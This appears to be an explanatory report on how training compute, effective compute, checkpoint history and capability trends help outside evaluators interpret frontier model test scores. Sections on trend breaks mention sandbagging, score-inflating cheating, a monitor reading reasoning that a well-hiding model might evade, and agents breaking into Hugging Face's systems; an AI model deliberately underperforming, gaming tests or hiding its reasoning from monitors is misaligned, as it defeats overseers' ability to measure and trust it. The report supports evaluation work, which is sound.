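# Training compute and checkpoint history as context for frontier model evaluations

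## What a test score leaves out about how a model was trained

A frontier model evaluation is a set of tests that measures what one of the most capable AI models can do, often before its developer releases it. Developers run most of these tests themselves, and a few outside organisations run their own as a check. Training information covers how much computation went into making the model, which saved version the testers received, and how much training was still to come. Outside evaluators usually see little of this information, which makes their scores harder to interpret.

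An evaluator might have two weeks of API access to an unreleased model. The API lets the evaluator send prompts and read the model's answers, but it doesn't show the model's training history. After two weeks, the evaluator might have a score showing that the model completed 60% of a set of software tasks, compared with 50% for the developer's previous model.

A score of 60% doesn't show whether a model did as well as its training should have allowed. A ten-point gain may look large if the developer only trained the old model for a few more weeks, but small if it used ten times as much computation as before. In the second case, the evaluator has some reason to suspect that the tests missed something, perhaps because the prompts and tools were poor or the model deliberately underperformed. When the evaluation organisation METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, OpenAI assured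 it that the results fitted the trend in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods), but this claim was unverified.

The score also cannot show whether the model's training compute has exceeded a threshold set by a regulator or the developer. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training takes more than 10^25 operations, regardless of its test scores.

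Finally, a score applies only to the version that the evaluator tested. The released model may be stronger if training continues before release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a model may change significantly during a 20-business-day test period, perhaps so much that the tested version is a poor guide to the deployed one.

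### How developers train a model

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, to predict what comes next in a text. Training adjusts these numbers, starting with pretraining, in which the model predicts each of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from those before it. After each batch of text, the training program measures how wrong the predictions were and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The pretraining loss is the average error on text that the developer kept out of training. Pretraining produces the base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions.

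Post-training covers everything after pretraining. In fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or an automatic check, such as a test of whether code runs correctly.

Post-training used to take far less computation than pretraining. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimated that fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 1% as much computation as pretraining it. For R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the computation for post-training. Erben and colleagues write that they would probably not have expected so large a share a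 year earlier. Both figures describe models from 2024 and early 2025, so they are a weak guide to the split in current models.

Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the model's parameters, called checkpoints. Checkpoints let the developer resume after a hardware failure or branch by training several post-trained models from one base model. The checkpoint lineage is the record of which checkpoint came from which and what the developer did in between. The final checkpoint is the version the developer declares it will release. The training schedule lists the planned stages of the run, with their lengths and dates. For instance, an outside evaluator might receive a checkpoint from the middle of reinforcement learning, with three weeks left in the schedule.

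### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, where each operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, distinguishes FLOP, a quantity, from FLOP/s, the speed of a chip. The two are often confused because their abbreviations are so similar.

A short formula gives a fair estimate of training compute:

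C = 6ND

In the approximation C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. To predict one token, the model uses each active parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2N operations. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for all D tokens.

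Many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. N includes only the active parameters because those a token skips require no computation for that token.

As an example, an invented model has 200 billion active parameters, and its developer trains it on 20 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

NVIDIA's H100 chip has a peak speed of close to 10^15 FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision common in training. Erben and colleagues estimate that training runs achieve between 20% and 60% of peak speed in practice. At 40%, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would take about 69 days to train the invented model.

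The formula works well for ordinary pretraining. Erben and colleagues checked it on Llama 3.1 405B, where it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. The formula ignores the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate each token to earlier ones. The compute they need grows with the length of the text, so a more detailed formula would be necessary if developers began training mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens.

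Compute for reinforcement learning is harder to count, because the model has to generate its attempts before it can learn from them, and 6ND covers only the learning. An extreme case is AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 program that taught itself Go by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that choosing one move in self-play took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11, several hundred times less. They would count both as training compute, since the moves were useful only for training that system. The invented model's 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP therefore covers only pretraining. If its developer split its compute as DeepSeek did for R1, with 20% for post-training, total training compute would be 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

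Across 231 language models that Erben and colleagues show, those trained with more compute tended to have lower error in predicting text. Training compute is less closely linked to performance averaged over many tasks, though the link is still good enough for rough forecasts. It is an unreliable guide to performance on any single task. An evaluator who knows a model's training compute can therefore roughly predict its general ability, but can predict much less about how it will do on a particular hacking exercise.

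A score depends on both training compute and the computation a model uses while it takes the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has found that scores on some benchmarks keep rising as models get more computation per task, because each increase makes another group of tasks solvable. Two evaluators who allow different amounts of computation could therefore report different scores for the same checkpoint.

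### Outside evaluators and the information they receive

Few organisations test frontier models before release. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that focuses on how much work models can do on their own. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. Developers cooperated in twelve, and the other three concerned the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies give it access and free usage. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are government bodies. Apollo Research is a private organisation that looks mainly for deceptive behaviour.

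According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for regular audits of AI companies, most outside evaluators had only black-box access as of December 2025, meaning they could only send prompts and read answers. Time has also been short. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

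Access has since widened in places. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the pilot gave METR access to the companies' most capable internal models and some non-public information, such as how the companies used those models internally. But such access is not standard. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, in six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved (Goyal, Cen and Ho, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026).

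Charnock and colleagues sort the non-public information an evaluator would want into four groups and describe three levels of disclosure for each. The table gives examples from the lowest and highest levels. "Dual-use" topics have both legitimate and harmful applications.

| Group | Minimal disclosure | Comprehensive disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Excluded topics and sources; included dual-use topics | Detailed composition of the datasets; filtering methods; controlled searches of the data |
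| Deployment configurations | The standing instructions given to the model; its tools and permissions | Design of the software that lets the model act as an agent |
| Internal evaluations | Brief statements about the developer's own tests, including conflicting results | Full reports and transcripts of attempts to provoke harmful behaviour |
| Safety mitigations | List of safeguards, known weaknesses and types of incident | Direct access to safety filters; the data used to train refusals |

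None of the four groups includes training compute. They also omit pretraining loss, checkpoint lineage and the training schedule, which the paper does not discuss elsewhere. The closest it comes is a brief mention of "post training details", in its discussion of the highest access level, as an aid to understanding how training data affects behaviour.

Charnock and colleagues include checkpoints under access to the model. At the lowest of their three access levels, a black-box evaluator could query versions from various points in training. That would be useful, but the evaluator could test several checkpoints without learning how much compute separated them or whether any of them was final.

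The omission probably stems from the paper's purpose and method. Charnock and colleagues focus on finding dangerous capabilities in a given model, and knowing what data the model was trained on and which safeguards are switched on helps a great deal with that. They also based their classification partly on published evaluation reports and existing standards, so it tends to reflect what evaluators were already getting. They acknowledge that private arrangements may differ.

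*Frontier AI Auditing*, published the same month, goes further and proposes four levels of audit. Auditors at the lowest level would have access to multiple checkpoints. The next level adds samples of training logs and records of how the company allocated its computing power, and the third adds detailed compute accounting. The accounting is mainly meant to detect undisclosed training runs, but much of the same paperwork would also help readers interpret a score. At the lower levels, auditors would probably have to take a company's claims about compute on trust.

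In the literature on audits, "compute" often means something other than training compute. Goyal and colleagues measure how far an auditor's compute can make up for limited access to a model. They use "compute" to mean the size of the small neural network that the auditor trains to detect, for example, whether a model is lying.

An evaluator with training information could use it to place the model on a capability trend, judge whether it has crossed a threshold, and anticipate gains before release. If the invented model's predecessor took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the evaluator could check whether the score rose as much as expected from earlier fourfold increases in compute. The new model's 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP would put it above the EU's compute threshold, which its predecessor did not reach. If the schedule showed another month of reinforcement learning after the tested checkpoint, the evaluator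 would have good reason to treat the score as provisional.

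## How effective compute is calculated

Raw training compute is a fair basis for comparing two models only if their developers used similar training methods. They usually didn't, because these methods improve quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives an example in its 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3, a 2020 model, but scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. An evaluator who looked only at training compute would have expected similar scores.

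Effective compute adjusts for better methods:

effective compute = raw training compute × compute multiplier

The compute multiplier is how many times as much compute an older reference recipe would need to match the new one. A recipe is everything the developer chooses apart from the amount of compute, including the network design, the training data and the rule for adjusting the parameters. The reference recipe has a multiplier of 1, so readers can't interpret a figure for effective compute unless the developer names the reference.

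Suppose the developer of the invented model, which took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain, builds a successor with 3 times the raw compute and a new recipe whose multiplier is 2.5. The successor's raw compute is 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Its effective compute is 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, or 7.5 times that of the first model. With the old recipe, the developer would have needed 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP of raw compute to get an equally good base model.

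### Measuring the compute multiplier

Training a frontier model twice just to compare recipes would cost too much, so developers compare them on smaller runs. They train models with each recipe at several scales, perhaps 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP, and measure the pretraining loss of every model on the same held-out text. They then fit a curve to each recipe's results:

L = E + A × C^(−a)

L is the loss and C is training compute. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited compute because text is never fully predictable. The rest of the loss, A × C^(−a), is the reducible loss. A sets how large it is, and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows.

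To find the multiplier, the developer takes the new recipe's loss at some amount of compute, finds how much compute the old recipe's curve needs for the same loss, and divides the second amount by the first. If both curves have the same E and a, the answer is the same at every scale:

multiplier = (A_old / A_new)^(1/a)

For example, suppose E is 1.70, a is 0.05, and the old recipe reaches a loss of 2.20 at 10^22 FLOP, so its reducible loss is 0.50. If the new recipe reaches 2.178 with the same compute, its reducible loss is 4.4% lower. The old recipe would need about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP to match that loss, so the multiplier is about 2.5. The result is very sensitive to small errors. If the new recipe's measured loss were off by 0.005, the multiplier would be about 2.0 or 3.0, depending on the direction of the error.

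With a = 0.05, each fourfold increase in effective compute cuts the reducible loss by about 7%, since 4^(−0.05) is 0.933. In the example, the total loss would fall only from 2.20 to about 2.17. The successor's 7.5-fold increase would cut the reducible loss by about 10%.

The exponent varies with the data and with how the developer splits text into tokens. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.093 from its own small training runs and cites 0.154 from a 2022 Google DeepMind study. At 0.093, a fourfold increase in compute would cut the reducible loss by about 12%, and the same 4.5% gap between recipes would give a multiplier of only 1.6.

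A developer also has to test the whole recipe, because multiplying separately measured gains may not give the right total. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several improvements in one model, the total gain over an older design was 7.9 times, while multiplying the separate gains had predicted 21.7 times.

### What company policies mean by effective compute

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) defined "scaling" as making AI systems more capable through more training compute or better algorithms. That covers both parts of effective compute but gives no way to measure them. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines an increase of K in effective compute as an improvement on relevant tasks "equivalent to scaling up the baseline model's training compute by a factor of K". In that version, a fourfold increase is one trigger for fuller testing.

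The 2025 definition differs from the textbook calculation because it focuses on tasks relevant to dangerous capabilities. Anthropic planned to track effective compute on a weighted mix of datasets in fields such as coding and science. A training recipe that improved prediction of code but not of ordinary prose would get a higher multiplier on that mix than on general web text. Anthropic also called measuring effective compute an open research question and said it might replace the metric.

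The definition applies to pretrained models, so it leaves out post-training. Anthropic had no metric for gains from fine-tuning and better prompting, so it counted them in calendar time and made six months' worth a separate trigger.

OpenAI used similar terms in 2023. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's promise to test models "at every 2x effective compute increase". The quoted sentence doesn't specify a baseline or a metric. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) also lists finding and validating, without human help, "a 2x compute efficiency improvement" (a compute multiplier of 2 in the terms used here) as a sign of fully autonomous AI research.

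Heim argued in 2024 that effective compute suited internal company use better than regulation, because outsiders would struggle to check it and there was no agreed measure of performance to base it on. He also saw a commercial problem, since anyone who knows both a model's raw and effective compute can divide the second by the first and learn how much the developer's methods have improved.

An evaluator who hears that a model fits the trend in effective compute, as METR did about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, needs to know which reference recipe and performance measure the claim uses.

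### How fast training methods improve

An evaluator without the developer's multiplier might instead use an estimate for the whole field. These estimates differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

The clearest recent experiment is in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han. They took one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained combinations of them at several scales, up to 10^19 FLOP. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The datasets start with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and end with far larger collections such as UltraFineWeb, whose makers used a trained classifier to pick out useful text.

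Patel and Han compared the models by their scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks that are mostly multiple choice. They couldn't use loss because a model predicts text better when the text resembles its training data, so a fixed test text would favour whichever dataset was most like it. A model trained on pages linked from Reddit could have the lowest loss on similar pages and still be worse at answering questions. Benchmark scores are noisier than loss, so they repeated runs with different random starting points.

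At 10^19 FLOP, better data improved compute efficiency 12.0-fold and better model recipes improved it 3.7-fold. The two effects were largely independent, since simply adding them explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

It's hard to say how far this applies to frontier models. The invented model's pretraining took 2.4 million times as much compute as the largest of these runs. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because they have little capacity to spare for poor text. Strict filtering also leaves less data, so a large model would have to train on it many times, which tends to hurt performance. They add that many advances in model design mattered mainly because they kept training stable or saved memory, which made very large runs possible. An efficiency figure measured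 at 10^19 FLOP misses most of that benefit. The experiment also covered only public methods and did not test synthetic data, meaning text that AI models write for training.

Other researchers have worked from the records of released models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models. They then assumed that

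capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the return on extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The three families gave very different values of k, however, and the resulting range runs from 1-fold to 50-fold.

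MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher rate, 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. Its analysis includes post-training and fits a trend to the models that reached each capability level with the least compute so far, so the estimate depends on a handful of models. In the online discussion of the analysis, its author agreed that leaving out proprietary models with unknown compute was a weakness, but expected the omission to make the estimate too low. Epoch AI illustrates how misleading such trends can be with GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If that gain repeated every month, it would reach 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold, in a year.

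Steven Byrnes thinks most of these rates are misleading. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm have given less than a tenfold gain since 2018, apart from the Transformer (the network design behind current language models) and choosing its settings correctly. He accepts that better data has also helped, but doesn't put a yearly rate on it. He also disputes Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about 4-fold a year, and suspects that it double-counts some gains. For example, if a company buys more chips, the share of their peak speed that it can use might drop from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then get the share back to 60%, the company might call that a 1.5-fold compute multiplier, even though the extra operations are already included in its raw FLOP.

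Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, and he is guessing at what Amodei counted, but the warning about double-counting is sound. Amodei illustrates a compute multiplier by comparing costs in dollars, whereas effective compute is correct only if the multiplier compares operations. An evaluator should check which comparison a developer has used.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in compute efficiency |
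|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Matching existing capabilities with less compute, 2023–2025, including post-training | 16× to 60× |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training, including post-training | 10× (80% interval 2× to 50×) |
| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models, mostly pretraining | 6× (range 1× to 50×) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023, extrapolated from small runs | 2.1× |
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data, 2019–2025, at 10^19 FLOP | About 1.9×, if the two gains multiply |
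| Byrnes | Core learning algorithm only, since 2018 | About 1.3× |

Even Epoch AI's interval is too wide to help much with a single model. If the invented model's successor came a year later with 3 times the raw compute, a multiplier between 2 and 50 would make its effective compute 6 to 150 times the first model's. The evaluator needs a figure from the developer, but that figure can also be wrong for several reasons.

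### Multipliers that change with scale

The simple formula for the multiplier requires both recipes to have the same exponent. If the new recipe's exponent is larger, the multiplier grows with compute, C. With an exponent 10% larger, it grows in proportion to C^0.1, so a multiplier of 2.5 at 10^19 FLOP would become about 10 at 10^25 FLOP.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the design it largely replaced, grew with compute. They trained models with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a curve to the best results for each design. At a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. At a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach, it needed 29 times as much. Most later changes to the Transformer gave about the same gain at every scale they tested.

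Extrapolating to typical 2023 budgets of about 10^22 FLOP, they get a 3,360-fold gain since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, about 88% of it comes from two changes: the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and amount of data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier study based on published models, had estimated a 22,000-fold gain. Extrapolating this far is risky, and Epoch AI objected to an earlier version of their paper because it extrapolated from small experiments across about five orders of magnitude.

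The choice of reference recipe also matters when gains depend on scale. In an illustration from Gundlach and colleagues, a developer trains ever larger models using the same kind of Transformer. The multiplier stays at 2 when the reference is a standard Transformer but grows by about 63% a year when it is an LSTM, so a developer using the LSTM reference could report rapid progress in effective compute without changing its methods.

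An evaluator who wants to rely on a multiplier would have to ask for the reference recipe, the fitted exponents for both recipes, and the compute of the largest run behind each fit. If the largest test run used 10^22 FLOP and the final model used 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the developer has extrapolated by a factor of 7,200.

### Reinforcement learning compute

Pretraining loss measures the base model, so a multiplier based on it leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds later. Adding the operations from both stages together would include reinforcement learning but count every operation equally, even though an operation in reinforcement learning may add more or less capability than one in pretraining.

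Gains from reinforcement learning also follow a different curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri et al., 2025) fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of held-out problems that a model solves. As compute increases, the share rises slowly, then faster, then levels off at a ceiling. The paper found that different training methods have different ceilings. If an old method levels off at 60% and a new one at 70%, no amount of compute would take the old method to 65%, so the new method's compute multiplier over the old one is undefined at that level.

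Most training runs stop well before performance reaches its ceiling, according to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026). In that range, performance rises roughly with the logarithm of compute. Forecasts based on the early part of a run were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but were less reliable for coding and planning. A developer could probably predict the effect of doubling the compute for a mathematics run, but a prediction for a tenfold increase would be much less certain.

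The gain from a given amount of reinforcement learning also depends on the base model. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on mathematics and found that larger ones learn more efficiently. When compute was limited, though, the 32-billion-parameter model beat the 72-billion one, because each training step used less compute and it could take more of them. The same 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning could therefore improve two base models by quite different amounts.

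*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a possible way around the problem, a measure called intrinsic performance. A system's intrinsic performance is the least training compute needed to produce an equally good system. This avoids assuming a particular curve for the raw score, but finding the minimum requires training enough comparison systems, which would be expensive for a frontier model.

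An estimate of effective compute can also include a rough allowance for post-training. Heim wrote in 2024 that post-training methods could improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. That range predates most of the recent growth in reinforcement learning, so it is a poor basis for judging a current model.

For now, it seems better for evaluators to ask for pretraining and reinforcement learning compute as separate totals. They should check that the reinforcement learning total includes the compute used to generate the model's attempts as well as the compute used to train on them. The reward curve, with the tested checkpoint marked on it, would show whether reward was still rising or had levelled off by that point. If the developer also applied its previous reinforcement learning method to the same base model, even briefly, the result would help show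 how much of the improvement came from the new method and how much from a better base model.

### Synthetic data and distillation

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Counting only the student's compute gives a multiplier of more than 30, but this leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, without which the student could not exist. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate because such extra sources of compute could distort the link between a model's capability and the compute of its final training run.

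The gain from distillation is also more limited than an ordinary multiplier. If a developer's largest model so far took 10^25 FLOP to train, distillation can produce a model close to it with much less compute, but that doesn't show that another 10^25 FLOP would now produce a better one. Distillation may affect frontier models too, since Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's o3 learned partly from the larger GPT-4.5.

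Synthetic data causes a similar problem. Generating a token takes about 2 operations for each active parameter, so a teacher model the size of the invented model would use 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate 5 trillion tokens. That is about 8% of the invented model's pretraining compute, and whether it appears in the developer's total depends on the counting rule. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that there is no agreed standard. Most estimates cover only the final pretraining run, while the EU's AI Act also counts synthetic data generation.

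The evaluator needs to know which other models produced training data for the tested model, how much compute was used to generate that data, and how much was used to train those models. These figures should stay separate because one teacher model may produce data for many students, and adding its full compute to each of them would overstate the total.

### Computation spent on answers

Scores also depend on the computation a model uses during the test. If the invented model uses 500 tokens on a question in one test and 50,000 in another, the computation per question rises from 2 × 10^14 to 2 × 10^16 FLOP, while its training compute stays the same.

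Unlike a multiplier based on benchmark scores, one based on pretraining loss avoids this problem, because the model predicts each token of the test text without reasoning first. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained the equivalent of about 10 times more training compute on science and mathematics benchmarks. Part of that gain came from training and part from the longer answers, and the estimate doesn't separate them.

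Adding the computation used for answers to training compute would not improve effective compute as a measure, because the total would keep rising with the number of users while the model stayed the same. For the invented model, a billion answers of 50,000 tokens would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly as much as pretraining.

An evaluator can ask how many tokens and attempts the new model and the reference model were each allowed per task, and for both models' scores at several budgets. If the developer allowed the old model 2,000 tokens per question and the new one 50,000, some of the apparent multiplier may come from the larger budget. Running both models at both budgets would show how much.

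## Placing a model on a capability trend

Evaluators usually compare a new model's score with the scores of earlier models. A capability trend is a line fitted to those scores, plotted against release date or training compute. A trend break is a model or period that departs from the line by more than the line's uncertainty. Two widely used measures of capability are METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

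### Time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For 21 tasks, they had to estimate the length themselves.

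Each AI model then attempted every task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to its results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the task's length, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) is 0.5, so the model has a 50% chance when t equals h. With base-2 logarithms, a model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.7 would complete about 20% of eight-hour tasks and 80% of half-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon would be half an hour. Real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

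A model's time horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, though it is often mistaken for how long the model can work on its own. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

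Between 2019 and early 2025 the time horizon of frontier models doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240). It rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Kwa and colleagues were more confident in this slope than in any single model's horizon. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty for AI, so a test suite with easier tasks raises every model's horizon but leaves the slope much the same.

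*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the variation between people would shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

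Long horizons are harder to measure. METR (2026) moved to a new suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026, but by May it had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable even on that suite. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite has few very long tasks and that the times humans need to complete them are more often guesses. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

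Equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equal gains in ability either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Current models are far past the 3-to-30-minute range, but the older models that progressed through it still affect the slope of the long-run trend line.

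### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts models on one scale by combining their results on many benchmarks. It builds on the work by Ho and colleagues described earlier, and uses item response theory, a family of methods for comparing people who sat different exams. In a common version, which Epoch AI has used for a similar index of mathematics questions, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

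p = σ(a × (θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The analyst estimates all of these together from the full table of results. A new model that has only taken hard benchmarks can then be compared with an old one that only took easy ones, as long as other models link the two sets.

The time horizon formula has nearly the same shape, but METR sets each task's difficulty from how long it takes humans, so its results are in minutes and hours. ECI has no such outside unit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on its scale and GPT-5 scores 150, so a 20-point gain means little more than "as much as from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5". Nguyen and Fithian point out that ECI can include many more benchmarks because its scale isn't tied to human time. A few broken tasks should affect ECI less than the time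 horizon.

Anthropic has an internal version, AECI, which METR used in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders have little chance of checking conclusions drawn from AECI, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Neither measure establishes how big a jump in capability is. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units, the way one degree Celsius is always the same difference in temperature. If so, the steepness of a rise on a chart might not match the size of the gain in capability. An evaluator can still use a trend to see that a model is unusual for its date, but the trend is less help in judging how unusual it is.

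### What a point off the line can mean

A model may score above the trend line because it had far more training compute than usual, because its training methods were better, or because its score was inflated, for example by cheating. A model may score below the line because it had less compute or its training run went badly. The evaluator's elicitation (the prompting, tools and tuning used to bring out what a model can do) may also have been poor, or the model may have deliberately underperformed, which is known as sandbagging.

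Evaluators can't use release dates to distinguish between these explanations, because comparing a model with a trend over time means assuming that compute and methods improved at their usual pace. With a compute figure, they can check part of that assumption.

| Score against the date trend | Compute rose less than usual | Compute rose more than usual |
|---|---|---|
| Above the line | Better methods, or an inflated score | The extra compute may explain it |
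| Below the line | The smaller run may explain it | Poor elicitation, deliberate underperformance or a disappointing run |

Suppose that in the developer's earlier models the time horizon doubled with every fourfold increase in effective compute, and that the invented model has a horizon of four hours. Its successor has 3 times as much raw compute and 7.5 times as much effective compute. An evaluator would expect a horizon of about 7 hours from the raw figure and about 11 from the effective figure. If the successor's measured horizon is 7 hours, it looks normal to someone who knows only the raw figure. Someone who also knows the multiplier would see that it is about four hours below the trend and look for the cause.

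A gap that size could easily be measurement error. The interval for a single model often runs from less than half the estimate to more than twice it, so the evaluator would want to retest both models on the same tasks before drawing a conclusion. A fourfold or fivefold shortfall would be stronger evidence of a real difference.

The compute figure is useful for detecting sandbagging because the model cannot change it by answering badly. It doesn't distinguish sandbagging from poor elicitation, though, since in both cases the score is too low for the compute. To investigate elicitation, the evaluator can try other tools and settings. Before running the main tests, METR uses a small set of practice tasks to choose its scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps. The choice can matter a lot. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes with its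 own scaffold and at less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex scaffold.

An evaluator can check for sandbagging by reading the model's reasoning. METR examined 81 transcripts from two checkpoints of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, using a GPT-5-based monitor and manual review, and found no sign that the model considered underperforming. The monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test. These results are reassuring, but a model that hid its reasoning well would probably pass too.

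### The verdict on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR's November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied on a trend and a claim about compute. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval of 75 to 350 minutes. GPT-5, released about three and a half months earlier, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR described the improvement as on trend because the result fell between its seven-month and four-month trend lines and inside the 95% interval of both.

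The verdict looks weaker if GPT-5 is the starting point. A model released three and a half months after GPT-5 should have had a horizon of about 3 hours 12 minutes at a seven-month doubling time, or just over four hours at a four-month doubling time. The actual gain was 18%, and at that rate the horizon would take about fourteen months to double.

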